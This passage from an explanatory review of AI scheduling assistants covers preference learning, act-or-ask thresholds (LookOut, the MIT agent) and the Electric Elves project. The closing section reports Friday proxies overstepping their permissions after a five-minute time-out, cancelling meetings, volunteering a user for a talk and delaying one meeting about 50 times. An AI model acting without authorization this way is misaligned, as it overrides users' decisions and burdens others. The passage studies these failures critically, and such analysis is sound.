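A program could get this feedback without asking any questions, by watching the user move, delete and restore meetings. The experiment is therefore good evidence for detailed feedback but weaker evidence for asking questions. Learning from corrections is still difficult. *PEARL* (2026) reports high error rates for language models on simulated year-long calendars, even with feedback after every decision.

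### Where a weighted sum goes wrong

PTIME's first scoring function dealt only with days and times, and its developers had designed it for calendars with plenty of free time. People need more help when no available slot satisfies the request. To learn how people handle such cases, Berry and colleagues interviewed managers, administrative staff and researchers at SRI, who also logged their meeting requests for a week. The interviewees considered much the same factors but differed considerably in how they weighted them.

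The new model scored each schedule on seven criteria: the requested time window, the meeting's length, overlaps and conflicts with other meetings, the place, the participants, changes to existing meetings, and other people's preferences. The program had to combine these scores into one.

A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine scores on several criteria, but it assumes that the value of doing well on one criterion doesn't depend on the others. Suppose a user cares equally about a meeting's length and its time, so each has a weight of 0.5. Schedule A scores 0.9 for length and 0.3 for time. Schedule B scores 0.55 for both. The weighted sum puts A ahead, by 0.60 to 0.55. But the user may well prefer B, because a full-length meeting at a bad time isn't much use.

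Lowering the weight on length below about 0.42 makes B beat A, but then a schedule C that scores 0.3 for length and 0.9 for time easily beats B. A and C average 0.6 on each criterion, which is higher than B's score on either, so any weighted sum with positive weights ranks at least one of them above B. No such weights can describe a user who prefers the balanced schedule, B, to both of the lopsided ones.

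Berry and colleagues therefore turned to the Choquet integral, a way of combining scores that allows criteria to interact. They used the 2-order version, which considers criteria singly and in pairs:

F = Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ min(zᵢ, zⱼ).

Here zᵢ is the schedule's score on criterion i, aᵢ is a coefficient for that criterion alone, and aᵢⱼ is the interaction between criteria i and j. The second sum covers each pair once. A positive interaction means the two criteria are complementary, so the user gets the full benefit of one only if the other is also good. A negative interaction means one can stand in for the other.

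To apply this to the example, set a₁ and a₂ to 0.3 and the interaction a₁₂ to 0.4. Then

F(A) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48

F(B) = 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.55,

and B wins. The smaller of two numbers equals their average minus half the difference between them, so the same score can also take the form

F = 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ − ½ × 0.4 × |z₁ − z₂|.

This is the original weighted sum with a penalty for imbalance. Schedule A loses 0.12 because its scores are 0.6 apart, while B loses nothing. If the interaction is −0.4 and the overall weights stay the same, the penalty becomes a bonus, which suits a user who is happy if either the length or the time is right.

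| Schedule | Length | Time | Weighted sum | Interaction 0.4 | Interaction −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

PTIME could keep using a support vector machine to learn the coefficients, because the new score is still a weighted sum if the program treats the smaller score in each pair as an extra feature. The coefficients must stay within the limits that the Choquet model sets.

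The 2-order model is more realistic than a weighted sum but needs more coefficients. For seven criteria, a weighted sum needs 7, while the 2-order model needs 28, 7 for single criteria and 21 for pairs. The full Choquet integral would need 128, which would have made the search for good schedules extremely slow. The 2-order model can't represent an interaction among three criteria. It also left out how much a new meeting disturbs the schedule as a whole, which interviewees had mentioned, because such a criterion didn't fit the search method.

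### The first day

A program with 28 unknown coefficients has to serve a new user before it has any of their choices to learn from. Researchers call this problem a cold start. PTIME's developers dealt with it by asking users a few questions at the beginning.

SRI's team could have asked users about examples ("I'd rather have this schedule than that one") or about criteria ("overlap matters more to me than length"). groupTime, another scheduling system, used examples. SRI's team chose criteria, partly because users would have to absorb several people's calendars and preferences before they could judge an invented example, while most office workers already know what an overlap is. The system would also get real examples later, as the user scheduled meetings.

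The program asked its questions in a series of panels, and the user could move back and forth between them or skip any. On one panel, the user sorted the criteria into four groups. The program used the groups to estimate each criterion's importance and the criteria's relative positions to estimate trade-offs. It then turned the answers into numerical conditions and used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find coefficients that fitted them. If the user skipped every panel, the program gave the criteria equal weights and assumed no interactions between them.

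When a user's answers contradicted each other, as sometimes happens, PTIME loosened or dropped some of them until the rest were consistent. It didn't involve the user, because the developers judged that this would cause more confusion than it was worth. That is reasonable for a questionnaire, but it means some users could have had a model that left out part of what they had said, and not known it.

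As the user made choices, the program blended the stated preferences with the learned ones:

F′ = α(A · Z) + (1 − α)(W · Z).

Z contains the schedule's scores on the criteria and on pairs of criteria. A contains the coefficients from the panels, and W contains the coefficients learned from choices. The weight on the stated preferences, α, starts high and falls over time. If an option scores 0.8 by the stated preferences and 0.4 by the learned ones, its combined score is 0.76 when α is 0.9 and 0.48 when α is 0.2.

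This lets the program make personal suggestions from the first day without holding users to their first answers for ever. It works well if the learned coefficients improve as α falls. Someone who arranges two meetings a month supplies little evidence, so if α fell as fast for them as for a busy manager, poorly learned coefficients would soon replace the preferences they had stated.

### Preferences that asking creates

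Asking can also change the answer. Berry and colleagues cite earlier research on decision-making in which people felt they had to fill in a field on a form simply because it was there. The same research shows that questions can reshape people's preferences and even create new ones.

This can mislead a scheduling program. Suppose a user with no room preference fills in a form's "preferred room" field with last week's room, and the program records it as a soft constraint. The program may then rank a poor time in that room above a better time in another room. If the user takes the top option without much thought, the learner counts the choice as further evidence that the user prefers that room.

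PTIME's designers tried to reduce this risk by having users type requests in ordinary language, within limits. A user could write "prefer early" or leave that preference out, and no empty field implied that they had to answer. The screen showed example phrases above the typing area and a summary of the program's interpretation below it. Users could switch to a form, though it covered only some of the possible constraints. In SRI's tests, people generally preferred the typed version.

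Typing has its own problems. Users can't tell from a blank line that they can mark Bob as optional, and they may overestimate how much the software understands. The example phrases helped with both problems, but they can also influence users' preferences, since someone who sees "prefer early" may decide that an early time would be nice.

The designers chose not to ask about some preferences. A user might want a meeting late in the 10:00 hour or soon after noon, but not between 11:00 and 11:30. Such a preference is tedious to write down, and the interviews suggested that people rarely request meetings in that much detail. The designers thought it better for users to apply these preferences themselves when choosing from the list.

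A list of options can also bring out preferences. In Berry and colleagues' example, an imaginary user named Helen mentions her tolerance for overlapping meetings only after seeing her options. It is hard to say whether the list uncovered her preference or created it, but for scheduling the difference may not matter much if she would say the same next week. Her choice has one advantage over an answer on a form, because she accepted a real drawback, a meeting that Bob might have to leave early. A room preference that the user would drop at once for a better time should hardly count, but a form can't easily distinguish it from a strong one.

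### Stated preferences against observed ones

Berry and colleagues found only a weak correlation between people's stated preferences and their "true" preferences, as far as the team could establish them. Their tests with people also did not show that a model based on the panels was better than one with random coefficients, or that learning from choices brought the program closer to a user's true preferences. The learning did converge when the feedback was simulated and consistent.

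These results don't show whether asking failed or the test was too weak to detect a benefit. The test had few participants, and they made few choices. An acceptable schedule was usually among the first three, so better learning could not improve the list much. Users were satisfied with PTIME's behavior, but apparently a fairly poor model would have satisfied them too.

People may also have taken the first acceptable option without looking for the best. This would undermine the learning method. A user who picks the third option has probably read and rejected the first two, but may never have looked at the other seven. Only two of the nine comparisons would then be reliable, and if the user picks the first option, none would be. A more cautious program could count only the options listed above the chosen one, but it would learn more slowly.

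A weak match with the user's full ranking isn't always a serious fault, though. Berry and colleagues measured the match with Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings of n items:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Suppose a user would rank five schedules 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the program ranks them 1, 5, 4, 3, 2. The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ is exactly 0, yet the program has put the user's favorite first. Something like this seems to have happened with PTIME. Its learned rankings were inexact, but it became good at suggesting the schedules that users liked most.

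Watching users has a clear advantage over asking them because it takes no effort on their part. Earlier studies had found that people are reluctant to describe their preferences to a scheduling system unless doing so is easy and they expect to benefit, or their employer requires it. PTIME's panels were short and optional for this reason. Choosing from a list takes some reading, but a person arranging a meeting has to settle on a time anyway.

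Asking users is faster, at least at the start. CAP needed one to two months of entries before its suggestions were useful, while a stated preference takes effect at once. Asking also helps when circumstances change, since a professor can tell the program in one sentence that the seminar has moved to Friday. PTIME accepted such direct instructions, although its developers noted that old instructions can conflict with new ones or gradually become irrelevant.

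It is harder to say which method captures users' preferences more accurately. Calendar entries contain compromises, and Oh and Smith's method for discounting them depends on assumptions about how people compromise. Answers on a panel are free of those compromises, but they may describe how users would like to schedule rather than how they do, or cover only what the panel asked. If the user has read the list, a choice from it is better evidence than either, because it is a real decision made with the alternatives in view.

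The type of preference probably matters more than the method. SRI's interviewees ruled out Friday afternoons because of childcare, and ruled out late meetings on days when they shared a car. People can state such preferences in a few words, whereas a program would need weeks to infer them and might never find the reason. Hardly anyone knows how much a meeting's length matters to them compared with its location, so to learn that, the program would do better to offer two real schedules and see which one the user picks.

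## When should an assistant act, ask or do nothing?

An assistant should act alone when the user very probably wants the action and a mistake would do little harm. Otherwise it should ask or do nothing. Researchers in the 1990s turned this common-sense rule into two methods. MIT's learning agent compared its confidence in each prediction with thresholds the user had set. Microsoft's LookOut could calculate the thresholds from the value of each possible outcome. LookOut's calculation is sound and researchers still build on it, but its inputs are hard to estimate accurately.

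### The MIT agent's two thresholds

The MIT agent predicted how its user would answer an invitation by comparing the new situation with each one in its memory, detail by detail. It treated two values of a detail as close if the user had usually responded to them in the same way, so it might treat two students as nearly interchangeable. It gave more weight to details that had predicted the user's actions well.

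The agent then took the five closest situations and scored each action by adding 1/d for every situation in which the user had taken it, where d is that situation's distance from the current one. Suppose the user accepted in four of the five, at distances 2, 4, 4 and 5, and declined in the fifth, at distance 6. Accepting scores 1.2 and declining scores 0.17, so the agent predicts that the user will accept.

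Kozierok and Maes attached a confidence to each prediction:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × n/5.

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest situation with the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of such situations among the five. d₂ and n₂ are the same measures for situations with any other action, and n is n₁ + n₂. Only situations within a distance of 12 count. A negative result is set to zero. In the example, the confidence is 1 − (2/4)/(6/1), or 0.92. A newer agent might have only one acceptance, at distance 2, and one refusal, at distance 6, which would give a confidence of 0.27.

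The user set two confidence thresholds, which Maes and Kozierok called "tell-me" and "do-it". Below the tell-me threshold, the agent did not show its prediction. Between the two it made a suggestion, and above the do-it threshold it acted without asking. Raising the tell-me threshold, like making CAP more cautious, led to fewer suggestions but a larger share of correct ones. Users could set different thresholds for different actions, and Maes and Kozierok expected them to require more confidence for actions that were harder to reverse. If the agent acted wrongly, the user could find the action in its report and tell it not to do that again.

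Kozierok and Maes tested seven agents in their simulated office. They left each agent's first five predictions out of the results because these were essentially random. After those, all seven agents learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most correct ones and low confidence in almost all wrong ones. The paper reports these results as graphs without percentages, so they can't be compared with CAP's 47%. Twice during the simulation, the agents also had to find a time within a given week for the whole group to meet. Every simulated person could accept the times they found. The second time was inconvenient for two people, but a check by hand found nothing better.

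Thresholds would be harder to choose in an office than the graphs suggest. Kozierok and Maes drew example thresholds on one agent's graph after it had made all its predictions, when the graph already showed which level separated the right ones from the wrong ones. A real user has to choose a level before knowing whether the next prediction will be right. Maes and Kozierok planned to show users such graphs of past predictions, which would help, but they expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the learning.

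The confidence formula combines distances and counts in a sensible way, but it doesn't ensure that predictions with a confidence of 0.92 are right 92% of the time. Users would have to learn from experience how often such predictions are right.

### Confident about what?

An agent may be able to solve a scheduling problem that the user doesn't want it to solve. *Polite Personal Agents* (Schiaffino and Amandi, 2006) gives the hypothetical example of a manager who schedules a meeting for five o'clock on Friday with an employee who never attends Friday evening meetings. The agent could warn the manager, suggest another date, or change the date itself. Under the MIT method, the agent takes more initiative as its confidence in the right date increases, even if this manager only ever wants a warning.

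Schiaffino and Amandi surveyed 42 people who had used software agents, including some members of their own research group. 60% could name situations where they clearly preferred one kind of help to another. Only 10% did not mind being interrupted, 14% would not tolerate it, and the other 76% accepted it for something important and relevant. The researchers then built a program that learned these preferences separately from scheduling preferences. It recorded each situation, the kind of help it gave, whether it interrupted and how the user reacted, and looked for recurring combinations.

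In a test on 39 sets of 30 to 125 calendar interactions each, the new program gave the right kind of help 70% of the time, compared with 60% for the confidence method. The difference was clear when a user wanted only a warning about a frequent problem, because the confidence method had enough examples of the problem to make a suggestion or act instead. The two performed similarly on rare problems.

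Schiaffino and Amandi built the interactions from preferences that 12 people had described in interviews. The experiment therefore measures how well each method matched what people said they wanted, and PTIME's developers found that this may differ from what people choose. Even so, the experiment reveals a gap in the MIT design. *PRISM* (2026) fills it by using one probability that the user needs help and another that the user will accept it.

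### How LookOut chose

LookOut based its decisions on a text classifier's estimate of whether the user wanted help. Half of the messages in the classifier's initial training set called for scheduling.

Horvitz's rule was to choose whichever of doing nothing, asking or acting had the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the user, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Horvitz used symbols rather than values, so the numbers here are invented.

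| | User wants to schedule | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Asking is a little worse than acting when the user wants the appointment, because answering takes time. When the user doesn't want it, asking is much less annoying than opening an appointment form that covers the message they are reading.

If p is the probability that the user wants to schedule, the expected utilities are

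act: 1 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p

ask: 0.8 × p + 0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.1p

do nothing: 0.4 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p.

At p = 0.6, acting is worth 0.68, asking 0.76 and doing nothing 0.64, so LookOut should ask. To find where the best option changes, set two of the expressions equal. Doing nothing and asking are equally good when

1 − 0.6p = 0.7 + 0.1p,

which gives p = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Asking and acting are equally good when

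0.7 + 0.1p = 0.2 + 0.8p,

which gives p = 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The program should stay silent below 0.43, ask between 0.43 and 0.71, and act above 0.71.

Suppose the action is cancelling an existing meeting, and cancelling an important one by mistake has a utility of −5. The expected utility of acting becomes −5 + 6p, which exceeds the expected utility of asking only when p is above 5.7/5.9, or about 0.97. The lower threshold stays at 0.43, so the program now asks in nearly every case where it would previously have acted. Maes and Kozierok advised higher thresholds for actions that are hard to reverse, and this calculation is a way to decide how much higher.

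The thresholds can also change during the day. An unwanted appointment form is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry. If being in a hurry lowers the utility of wrongly doing nothing from 0.4 to 0.1, the program should start asking at p = 0.30 instead of 0.43. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes this line of research as the sharpest early statement of the problem of deciding when a system should take the initiative.

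Users could change LookOut's utilities or set the two thresholds directly. They could also turn off automatic help and click an icon when they wanted the service. In that mode, LookOut could put a red check mark on the icon whenever it would otherwise have acted, and users could move the cursor over the icon to see what it would have done. This let cautious users check how good its decisions were before relying on it.

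### Horvitz's twelve principles

Weighing costs, benefits and uncertainty before acting is one of twelve principles that Horvitz proposed for combining automation with direct control by the user. In brief, they are:

1. Automate only where it is clearly better than doing the task by hand.
2. Allow for uncertainty about what the user wants.
3. Consider the user's attention when timing help.
4. Choose actions by their expected costs and benefits.
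5. Ask questions to settle important doubts, but count the cost of bothering the user.
6. Let the user start and stop the service easily.
7. Keep the cost of wrong guesses low.
8. Do less when less certain.
9. Let the user complete or correct the result.
10. Follow the social manners people expect of a helpful assistant.
11. Remember recent exchanges, so that the user can refer back to them.
12. Keep learning from the user.

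When a program is uncertain, it can do part of a task instead of all or none of it. Suppose the user clearly wants to schedule a meeting, but LookOut can't tell which day the email refers to. Drafting the appointment might be worth 1 on the right day and 0.4 on the wrong one, since the user would have to undo it. Opening the calendar at the right week, as LookOut did with vague messages, might be worth 0.8 in either case. Drafting is then the better choice only if the probability of having the right day is more than two-thirds.

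Making mistakes easy to correct can reduce the need for questions. If a user can dismiss an unwanted draft with one keystroke, the draft's utility might rise from 0.2 to 0.6. With the other values in the table unchanged, the program should then act whenever p is above 0.40, and asking is never the best option. Answering a question takes the user about as much effort as dismissing a draft, but the draft may save some work.

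LookOut had an optional mode in which an animated character spoke its questions and listened for the answers. Users could accept with "yeah" or "do it" and refuse with "nah" or "go away". If the user ignored the question, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer before leaving if the user probably wanted the service or made a thinking sound such as "hmm".

Microsoft's Office Assistant, an animated helper sold with its office programs, was harder to dismiss. *Making Agents Less Annoying* mocks it for doing somersaults as it left after the user had declined its help. Lumière, the research project behind the Office Assistant, had included a "volume control" that let users change how likely they had to be to need help before help appeared.

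Before offering help, LookOut waited about as long as a user would take to read the message and be ready to schedule. To estimate this delay, Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on each message before they opened the scheduling tools themselves. The delay was short for brief messages, rose steeply with length and then levelled off, at under ten seconds for the user whose data Horvitz plotted. LookOut could learn a separate pattern for each user.

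*Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) extended this idea to messages of all kinds. Its Notification Platform used calendars, microphones, cameras and computer activity to estimate how busy a person was, then compared the cost of interrupting them with the benefit of delivering a message now rather than later. For example, immediate delivery might be worth an extra 50 cents, while an interruption costs 80 cents if the person is concentrating and 20 cents if not. If there is a 70% chance that the person is concentrating, the expected cost is 62 cents and the message should wait. At 30%, the expected cost is 38 cents and the system should deliver the message immediately. A related method set a deadline for each message and had the device look for a good moment to deliver it before then.

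### Where do the utilities come from?

The thresholds are only as good as the utilities used to calculate them, and few people could say whether a needless question is worth 0.7 or 0.6 to them. LookOut came with default utilities. Four years later, Horvitz and colleagues had users adjust preset interruption costs with sliders, and were still working on easier ways for people to express these preferences.

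Horvitz's 1999 paper gives little evidence that LookOut's defaults were right. The timing data came from real users, but Horvitz reported no trial of whether people scheduled faster with LookOut, how often they kept its drafts, or whether choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing worked better than a simple button.

A later experiment found that designers can easily misjudge which mistakes bother people more. For *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) built an imitation of Outlook that highlighted meeting requests in emails. Clicking a highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar. Each participant handled 20 emails with one of two versions, both of which got 10 emails right. One version raised eight false alarms and missed two requests, while the other raised two false alarms and missed eight requests.

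Kocielnik and colleagues expected people to prefer the version with fewer false alarms, which they describe as the general belief among practitioners. The 325 participants in the analysis instead preferred the version that missed fewer meeting requests. They rated its accuracy 13 percentage points higher, although the two were equally accurate, and their acceptance of it averaged 5.65 on a seven-point scale, against 5.12 for the other. The researchers think this is because users can ignore a wrong highlight, but when the program misses a request, they have to read more carefully and enter the meeting by hand.

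Suppose a false alarm lowers a user's utility by c and a miss lowers it by m. The first version then lowered utility by 8c + 2m and the second by 2c + 8m. The first total is smaller whenever m is greater than c. If people's ratings reflect these losses, a miss was worse for them than a false alarm, so a program that weighs the two should highlight a sentence even when it is somewhat less likely than not to be a meeting request. However, the participants were paid to work through other people's emails for about ten minutes, and eight false alarms might be more annoying in one's own inbox every day.

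User ratings aren't a perfect guide to utilities either. Before they started, some participants used a slider to choose between more false alarms and more misses, although their version had already been randomly assigned. Among participants whose version missed eight requests, acceptance fell after use by 0.17 points for those given only the slider and by 0.81 points for those given no preparation. The groups were small (18 and 23 people), but the result suggests that feeling in control can make people more tolerant of the same mistakes.

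### Are the probabilities right?

The thresholds also depend on the probabilities being calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases given a probability of 0.8 turn out as predicted. Horvitz published no calibration check for LookOut. Its early estimates may have been too high, because half of its initial training messages called for scheduling, while the share in a real inbox may be closer to one in ten.

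Suppose the classifier gives a message a 0.8 probability of calling for scheduling, or odds of 4 to 1, on the assumption that half of all messages do. If the true share is one in ten, the odds have to be divided by nine, which makes them 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. By the thresholds in the example, the program would draft an appointment when it should have done nothing. LookOut continued to learn from the user's own mail, which could have corrected this over time, but early mistakes might have led people to switch it off first.

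Miscalibration is most dangerous where mistakes do serious harm. A program that may cancel a meeting only when its probability of being right is above 0.97 has to distinguish 0.98 from 0.95. In a hundred cases, you would expect about two mistakes at 0.98 and five at 0.95, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One person's calendar may never contain enough cancellations to check the estimate.

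Newer systems have the same difficulty. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) tests a separate component that decides when an agent should offer help. The researchers corrected its probabilities by dividing its raw score z by a constant fitted after training:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/3.27)).

A raw score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 before the correction and 0.65 after it. In the LookOut example, this drop would change the decision from acting to asking.

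The component intervened whenever the probability was above 0.5. Dividing the score never moves a probability across 0.5, so the correction doesn't change any decisions at that threshold. Choosing the best threshold for each run once its results were known raised F1 by at most 1.5 points. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines how many interventions were right with how many needs the agent caught. A threshold of 0.5 therefore seems adequate for suggestions, but F1 can't show whether it is safe for cancelling meetings, because it doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does.

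### The cost of the next question

Asking is worthwhile only if the answer could improve the decision enough to outweigh the bother of the question. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this test to agents built on language models. In the LookOut example, a reliable answer always leads to the right decision, which is worth 1 before subtracting the bother. At p = 0.9, acting without asking is already worth 0.92, so an answer can add only 0.08. At p = 0.6, it can add 0.32. The bother subtracts about 0.2 in both cases, so the program should ask at p = 0.6 and act without asking at p = 0.9.

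Horvitz's rule treats each message separately, but users can become more irritated as the questions add up. If ten emails a day have probabilities between 0.43 and 0.71, LookOut will ask ten questions, each justified by the calculation. Suppose the user's irritation lowers the value of asking by another 0.05. The range for asking then shrinks to between 0.50 and 0.64. If irritation lowers the value by 0.1, the range disappears, and the program should act above 0.57 and do nothing below it. When a mistake has a value of −5, however, the program should still ask between 0.57 and 0.95, even with the same 0.1 reduction. A designer who wants users to read the important questions therefore has to limit the number of unimportant ones.

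The rule also assumes the user is available to answer. LookOut could leave a question unanswered because the email would still be in the inbox later, but Electric Elves had to make decisions that could not wait.

A more basic objection to relying only on expected utility is that an assistant will do things the user never permitted if the benefit is large enough or the assistant is sure enough. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) keeps Horvitz's approach of weighing benefits against drawbacks, and counts interruptions, questions, wrong actions and loss of privacy separately. But it requires authorization no matter how large the benefit is. An agent that is 99% sure the user wants a meeting cancelled, but doesn't know whether it may cancel meetings, can therefore only ask.

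## What went wrong when assistants acted alone?

In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California let software manage their own meetings in a project called Electric Elves. The software cancelled an appointment with the division director, volunteered a researcher for a talk he didn't want to give, and postponed one meeting almost 50 times. We know a good deal about its failures because its builders also used and repaired it. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, blame the software's rigid way of passing decisions to users and taking them back, and its disregard for the burden those decisions placed on other people.

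### A proxy called Friday

Each researcher had a software proxy called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. If its user was running late, Friday could postpone the meeting and notify the other Fridays, which then notified their users. It could also cancel meetings, volunteer its user to give a research talk, order lunch and post the user's location on a web page. It contacted people through a dialog box on their workstation, a Palm handheld or a mobile phone. A GPS receiver attached to the handheld helped it locate them.

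The most common and most difficult decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew, while Friday had to guess from the calendar and the user's location. Friday couldn't keep asking, because answering constant questions would have been as much work for the user as managing the meetings by hand.

Waiting for an answer also wasted other people's time. If Friday got no reply about a meeting that was due to start, the other attendees sat in a room without knowing whether to begin.

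### Two decision trees and a time-out

The team borrowed its first design from CAP, the Carnegie Mellon assistant that learned from a professor's calendar. When a decision came up, Friday showed a dialog box with a description of the problem and a list of possible actions, such as delaying the meeting by five minutes or cancelling it. The user could use a checkbox to say whether Friday should ask again in similar situations.

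Friday learned two decision trees from the answers. An action tree predicted what the user would choose, and a permission tree predicted whether the user would let Friday do it without asking. The trees used about a dozen details, including the meeting's time and place, the number of attendees, and the user's seniority and current location.

*Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes a two-week trial in which five people used an assistant called Friday, and gives results for two of them. One user's Friday made no more mistakes after the first ten meetings, and that user gave it full autonomy. The other user chose a different action for almost every meeting, so Friday kept guessing wrong, and that user gave it no autonomy.

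Both users responded sensibly to what they had seen, but the first had seen only about ten meetings, all handled without error. A program that makes a mistake on one meeting in ten will still handle ten meetings correctly about 35% of the time. Two ordinary weeks are also unlikely to include many meetings where a mistake would be serious.

The first problem was that Friday waited indefinitely for an answer when the permission tree required it to ask the user. Colleagues arrived at the meeting room, heard nothing and wasted their time. The team therefore added a time-out, so that Friday made the decision itself if the user didn't answer within five minutes.

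The time-out helped, but it defeated the purpose of the permission tree. Friday referred a decision to its user because the user had wanted to make that kind of decision, but if the user didn't respond within five minutes, Friday made it anyway.

We can estimate how often this would have happened. Scerri and colleagues put the average response time at five minutes for a dialog box, an hour for a handheld, and about two days for the question of whether to give a talk. They also assumed that a user's chance of answering in the next minute didn't depend on how long the user had already been silent. Under that assumption, if the average response time is m minutes, the chance of getting no answer within five minutes is e^(−5/m).

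| Question | Average time to answer | Chance that the time-out comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Dialog box on a workstation | 5 minutes | 37% |
| Message to a handheld | 1 hour | 92% |
| Whether to give a talk | 2 days | 99.8% |

For talks, then, a five-minute time-out was almost the same as not asking. These percentages are calculated from the estimated averages, not counted from the project's records, but they suggest that no single time limit could suit all three kinds of question.

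### Four failures

With the time-out in place, the team ran the system around the clock. Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its training examples. A decision tree of this type is built to be right as often as possible, with all mistakes counted as equally bad. Suppose a rule for cancelling meetings is right nine times out of ten, a correct cancellation is worth 1, and a wrong one is worth −2. Following the rule is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2, or 0.7 on average. If the meeting is with the director and a wrong cancellation is worth −50, the average falls to −4.1, but the tree still recommends cancelling.

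David Pynadath's assistant, Friday, cancelled his group's weekly research meeting. It had asked him to decide, but he didn't answer before the time-out expired, so it made the decision itself and chose badly. Postponing the meeting a little would have given him more time to answer and disrupted everyone much less than cancelling it, but the time-out led straight to a final decision.

Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. The software had generalized from a few examples, and the time-out then made it act on that generalization.

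In the strangest failure, a Friday assistant delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, for a total of about four hours. It was applying its learned rule correctly. If a user who is about to be late usually asks for five more minutes, that is a good prediction every time. But the rule didn't account for the nuisance to the other participants, and Friday didn't plan far enough ahead to find that one long delay would be better than dozens of short ones.

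The AI Incident Database's *Incident 44* classifies the Electric Elves case as a failure of "specification", in which a system's behavior doesn't match what its designers intended. The repeated delays fit that description well, because the software acted as it had learned to, without accounting for anyone except its user.

Scerri and colleagues accept that decision trees might eventually have learned to handle all of this, but only with a very large amount of training data. I think the type of data needed is a bigger obstacle than the amount. Friday needs examples of meetings with the director to learn that it must not cancel them, and a user has few such meetings. Scerri and colleagues also don't report how many decisions the first design made, so we can't work out how often it failed.

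### Asking, buying time and acting

To fix the system, the team had Friday plan a sequence of steps, which they called a transfer-of-control strategy, instead of choosing once between asking and acting. Friday could pass a decision to the user, take it back, or gain time by changing the arrangements with other people, usually by delaying the meeting. The old time-out was a very simple strategy of this kind, in which Friday asked the user, waited five minutes, and then acted.

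An invented example shows why a longer sequence can be better. Suppose the right decision about a meeting is worth 10, and the user always decides correctly but answers only half the time. The software's own decisions are worth 0 on average, as they would be if it were right five times out of six but each mistake were worth −50. For now, the example leaves out any loss from waiting.

Acting immediately is worth 0. Asking and then acting is worth

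0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

Now suppose that Friday can delay the meeting at a cost of 2 and ask again, with the same chance of an answer. It needs the delay only if the first question goes unanswered, so the strategy "ask, delay, ask again, then act" is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 6.5.

A second delay with the same penalty would raise the value to 7.25, and a third to 7.63. The value keeps rising towards 8, so with these numbers Friday should keep delaying as long as the user is silent. This is the 50-delay failure again, even though this calculation includes a penalty for each delay. It goes wrong because the penalty is the same for the tenth delay as for the first, although people find each further delay more annoying.

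Suppose instead that the first delay costs 2, the second 4 and the third 6.

| Most delays allowed | Value at 2 per delay | Value at 2, then 4, then 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 6.50 | 6.50 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 7.63 | 6.63 |

When costs rise, Friday should delay at most twice. Scerri and colleagues proved that no single number of delays is best in every situation.

Delays are also most useful when the user is hard to reach but still reasonably likely to answer. If the chance of an answer is 10% instead of 50%, one delay lowers the strategy's value from 1 to 0.1, because Friday incurs a penalty for extra time that the user probably won't use. If the chance is 90%, the delay adds only 0.7, compared with 1.5 in the original example, because Friday seldom needs the extra time.

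### When to stop waiting

The full model includes the cost of keeping people waiting. If Friday asks at time 0 and takes the decision back at time T, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_user − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_software − W(T)].

p(t) describes how likely the user is to answer at each moment, the two Qs are the average values of the user's decision and the software's, and W(t) is the penalty for keeping everyone waiting until time t. The integral covers the cases where the user answers in time, and the last term covers the cases where Friday has to decide.

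Friday should take a decision back once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the benefit of having the user decide. Suppose each minute of waiting does 1 unit of harm and the user has a 20% chance of answering in any given minute. The expected further wait is then always five minutes, which does 5 units of harm. If the user's decision is worth 10 units more than Friday's, Friday should keep waiting, even after half an hour of silence, because the calculation hasn't changed. Taking the decision back makes sense only if each minute of waiting becomes more harmful or an answer becomes less likely.

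In an office, both usually happen. People waiting in a meeting room are more annoyed by the tenth minute than by the first, and a user who hasn't replied after half an hour probably hasn't seen the question. Scerri and colleagues modelled the annoyance as rising exponentially. They assumed that the chance of an answer changes only when the user moves, since people answer much faster at their desks.

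Scerri and colleagues then calculated the value of several strategies for typical meetings. "Small" means a small meeting in which the user takes an active part, and "large" means a large one in which the user mostly listens.

| Meeting and user's location | Act alone | Ask, then act | Ask, delay, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
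| Large, in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

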